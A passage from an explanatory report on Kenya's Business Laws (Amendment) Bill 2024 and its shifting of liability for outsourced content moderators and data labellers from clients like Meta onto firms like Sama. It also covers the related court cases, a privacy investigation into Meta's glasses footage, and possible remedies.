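The bill is also unclear about freelancers. Someone who labels pictures at home for an outsourcing firm might count as an employee under clause 10, but if she has only a contract *for* services, nobody fits the bill's definition of her employer. Kimani Ichung'wah, the National Assembly's majority leader, told MPs the bill would fully recognise remote workers, allAfrica reported. *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026) reports that Frida Mwangi of the Kenya Union of Gig Workers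 thinks the wording will leave loopholes.

### Ruto, Cheruiyot and the workers' challenge

President Ruto described the change more simply on 9 December 2024, at the public meeting where he spoke of Sama's plan to move to Uganda. He said that because of the new law, "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* (2025) quotes these remarks.

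Ruto misdescribed the bill, which explicitly makes an outsourcing firm like Sama responsible for its employees' claims. He also spoke before the Senate had given the bill its first reading, which happened in March 2025. Two days after the meeting, he signed a different bill with the same name, the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024, which was mostly about banking and credit. The shared name may explain some of the confusion.

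Aaron Cheruiyot, the senator who sponsored the outsourcing bill, told critics that the clause came from the trade ministry, which had gathered proposals from businesses, and that it would attract employers for young Kenyans. He argued that the employment agreement is between the worker and the outsourcing firm, and that Kenyan law would still apply to it. He also accepted that tighter drafting could hold the firms to a higher standard, according to Kenyans.co.ke.

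Workers' groups see the bill as a reaction to Meta's defeat in the Court of Appeal on 20 September 2024. The timing gives this view some support, but the trade ministry had called for public proposals on business law a week before the judgment. The ministry could have added the outsourcing clauses afterwards, or it could have been responding to the lawsuits, which had been running for two years. Ruto's remarks are better evidence of a link with the lawsuits than the date of the appeal ruling.

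The Senate passed the bill on 7 August 2025. Workers say they had sent senators four detailed submissions and that the senators adopted none of their recommendations. In September, 35 of the workers asked the High Court to stop the bill, arguing that the Senate had ignored its constitutional duty to consult the public. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that campaigns on technology companies' treatment of workers, supported them.

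Justice Bahati Mwamuye dismissed their case in June 2026 because the bill was still before Parliament and couldn't be challenged until it became law. He didn't decide whether the clause was fair, so the workers can presumably sue again if the bill passes. In July 2026 the bill was at its second reading in the National Assembly, which planned to resume debate after 28 July. There seem to be no reports that it has passed since.

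### What Kenya offers outsourcing firms

*The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (Kenya Gazette, 2024) would also help foreign investors. Each holder of an investment certificate could get six work permits for shareholders or partners and six for managers and technical staff. A single government centre would handle tax, business permits, immigration and labour rules. These clauses would not help an outsourced moderator whose employer hasn't obtained a permit for her.

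The Ministry of Investments, Trade and Industry also wants to use special economic zones, where companies get tax and other advantages. Its *Explainer of the Proposed Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024) proposed a new definition of outsourcing for these zones and more certainty about investors' benefits over ten years. The Senate bill leaves those proposals out. The name of Sama's Kenyan company, Samasource Kenya EPZ, refers to the country's export processing zones, so Sama probably had some tax advantages already.

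This fits the government's older approach of promoting Kenya abroad and promising many jobs. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the government's desire for outsourcing jobs has effectively put it on Meta's side. That seems a fair description of Ruto's remarks, but not of what other officials have done. The ICT ministry has drafted standards for data work, and the data-protection commissioner has investigated Meta.

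### The investigation into Meta's glasses

The commissioner's office confirmed on 31 March 2026 that it had opened an investigation on its own initiative into possible privacy violations involving Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. According to HapaKenya (2026), more than 150 organisations signed a letter supporting the investigation. Footage from the glasses showed people's bank card details as well as the private moments that labellers had described to journalists.

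The investigation also raises the question of responsibility under data-protection law, which usually distinguishes the company that decides why and how to use personal data (the controller) from a company that handles the data on its behalf (the processor). Meta could be the controller of the footage even if only Sama's employees watched it in Kenya. Data-protection law therefore already provides a way to hold a client responsible, whereas under employment law the moderators have to show that Meta was more than a customer.

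HapaKenya mentions speculation that Meta ended Sama's contract to distance itself from the investigation. Sama issued its 1,108 redundancy notices only 16 days after the commissioner's office confirmed the investigation. But Meta had emptied the labellers' task queues in late February, so the investigation can't have caused that first pause, though it might have made Meta less willing to resume the work.

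A fine alone would have mattered little to Meta, because Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 capped administrative fines at 5 million shillings, about $39,000. An order to stop using the footage, or similar investigations in richer countries, could have cost it much more. The commissioner doesn't appear to have published any findings yet.

### Does liability drive work away?

The trade ministry says that court cases and unclear law have made some outsourcing firms delay or reconsider coming to Kenya. It doesn't name the firms, say how many there were or explain what else worried them. Firms also have a reason to tell a ministry that they would invest if it changed the law.

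The named examples all have other possible causes.

| Event | How legal risk may have contributed | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's moderation left Nairobi in 2023 | A court order protected the Sama moderators' contracts | Majorel had a site in Accra, where costs in dollars had fallen |
| Sama considered moving to Uganda | Ruto says it wanted to escape the lawsuits | Sama already had a centre there, and the threat gave it leverage |
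| Meta ended Sama's labelling contract in 2026 | Lawsuits and a privacy investigation were under way | Workers had talked to journalists, and Meta says Sama missed its standards |

The first example is the strongest, and the last is the weakest because the labelling contract continued for three years after the moderators' lawsuit began.

The Ethiopia case gives clients another reason to worry about having an office in Kenya. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group accuse Meta of amplifying hatred during the war in Tigray. The High Court decided in 2025 that it could hear the case because Facebook's moderation centre was operating in Nairobi when the claimants filed it. A client that outsources moderation to Kenya may therefore expose itself to claims from people who never worked there. But closing the office doesn't remove all the risk, because Motaung's lawyers also relied on Meta's Kenyan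 users and advertising.

Liability should matter more to a client when the likely awards are larger. Suppose a client sees a one-in-ten chance that a court will award each of its Nairobi moderators $20,000. The expected cost is $2,000 per moderator, or about $42 a month over four years, which would add 4–5% to what the client pays for each moderator. Few clients would leave over that. But if the award were the $1.1 million that each moderator seems to be claiming, the expected cost would be about $2,300 a month, which would roughly triple the price.

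The legal risk also depends on the task. A labeller who draws boxes around whales is unlikely to win damages for trauma, so a client worried about liability would move moderation first and might leave labelling in place. Meta did that in 2023. Its decision is better evidence for a narrow version of the government's claim, that lawsuits can drive away moderation, than for the broad version, that they threaten outsourcing as a whole. Kenya still had about 35,000 outsourcing employees in July 2025, ten months after the Court of Appeal ruled against Meta.

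Clear rules might attract firms even if the rules are strict, because an outsourcing firm can include a known cost in its price. The trade ministry complains that the current law is unclear. The government is promoting the bill's liability clause as an attraction, but a commercial lawyer told TechCabal that the bill could deter outsourcing firms by making them liable and raising their costs.

To test this claim, researchers would need the ministry's list of hesitant firms and the firms' own comparisons of possible sites. They could then compare new contracts for moderation, labelling and call centres before and after the main rulings, in Kenya and in similar countries such as Ghana and Uganda. If legal risk drives work away, moderation contracts should have fallen in Kenya compared with the other countries, while call-centre contracts, which carry little of this risk, should have changed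 much less. If all three types of contract fell together, prices or competition would be a more likely cause. Insurers' quotes would also show what the risk costs in each country.

### Who would pay, and could clients avoid it?

*Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 The Oversight Lab called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Any such reform faces the same two problems: the company with the money may not be the employer, and it can move its contracts elsewhere.

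Making clients jointly liable deals with the first problem. A client could still require the outsourcing firm to reimburse it for whatever it had to pay the workers, but that promise would be worthless if the firm went bankrupt. Clients would therefore have a reason to choose firms that are financially sound and treat workers decently. But a client could avoid the rule by moving the work to a country without one. It might also add another intermediary, which would make it harder for workers to prove whom they were working for.

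Minimum contract terms would help workers without requiring them to win a lawsuit. Parliament could require long notice periods, paid time between projects, or counselling that continues after the job ends. Kenya already regulates redundancies, and Sama said it issued its 2026 notices under section 40 of the Employment Act, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). But those duties fall on the employer, which here is Sama rather than Meta. Three months' pay for 1,108 people at Sama's salary floor would be about 102 million shillings, or $790,000. That is a small amount for Meta but could be a serious burden for a supplier that has just lost its biggest client.

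The law could make the client share that cost, or make outsourcing firms pay into a fund in advance. A fund would protect workers even if a firm collapsed. Firms would probably pass some of the cost on to their clients, but if competition kept them from raising prices, they might hold down wages instead.

Whether clients would leave depends on how much the protections cost. In the earlier invented example, training a new labeller costs $320. If Kenyan protections added $60 a month per seat, a client moving to an otherwise identical city without them would recover the training cost in just over five months. If they added $10, it would take 32 months, and many clients wouldn't bother. Kenya could probably adopt modest protections by itself without losing much work, but expensive ones would be riskier.

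| Remedy | Who would pay first | How a client could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for outsourcing firms, as in the bill | Outsourcing firm | It has little to avoid unless the firm raises its prices |
| Joint liability for clients | Either company, but the client if the firm is bankrupt | Move the work abroad or hide behind intermediaries |
| Minimum contract terms | Outsourcing firm, unless the law makes the client share the cost | Switch to freelancers or move abroad |
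| Compensation fund | Outsourcing firms, through regular payments | Use firms or platforms outside the scheme |
| Joint African standards | Outsourcing firms and clients across the region | Move to a country that hasn't joined |
| Law in the client's home country | Client | Very difficult without moving the company itself |

Joint African standards would give companies less reason to move work between the countries that adopted them. An agreement within the East African Community would cover Uganda, where Sama reportedly considered moving, but not Ghana, where Meta's moderation went. A wider agreement that included Ghana would be harder to negotiate, and each government would be tempted to enforce it weakly to attract employers. Clients could still go to India or the Philippines, although moderators who speak Somali or Oromo would be hard to find there.

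A law in the client's own country would apply wherever the company sent the work. French law already requires very large companies to watch for serious abuses at their subsidiaries and regular suppliers. That may help workers in Nairobi whose employer belongs to Teleperformance, which is French, but Meta and OpenAI are American. Workers would also need lawyers who could bring a case thousands of kilometres away, and in Motaung's case it took 20 months just to get permission to deliver the papers.
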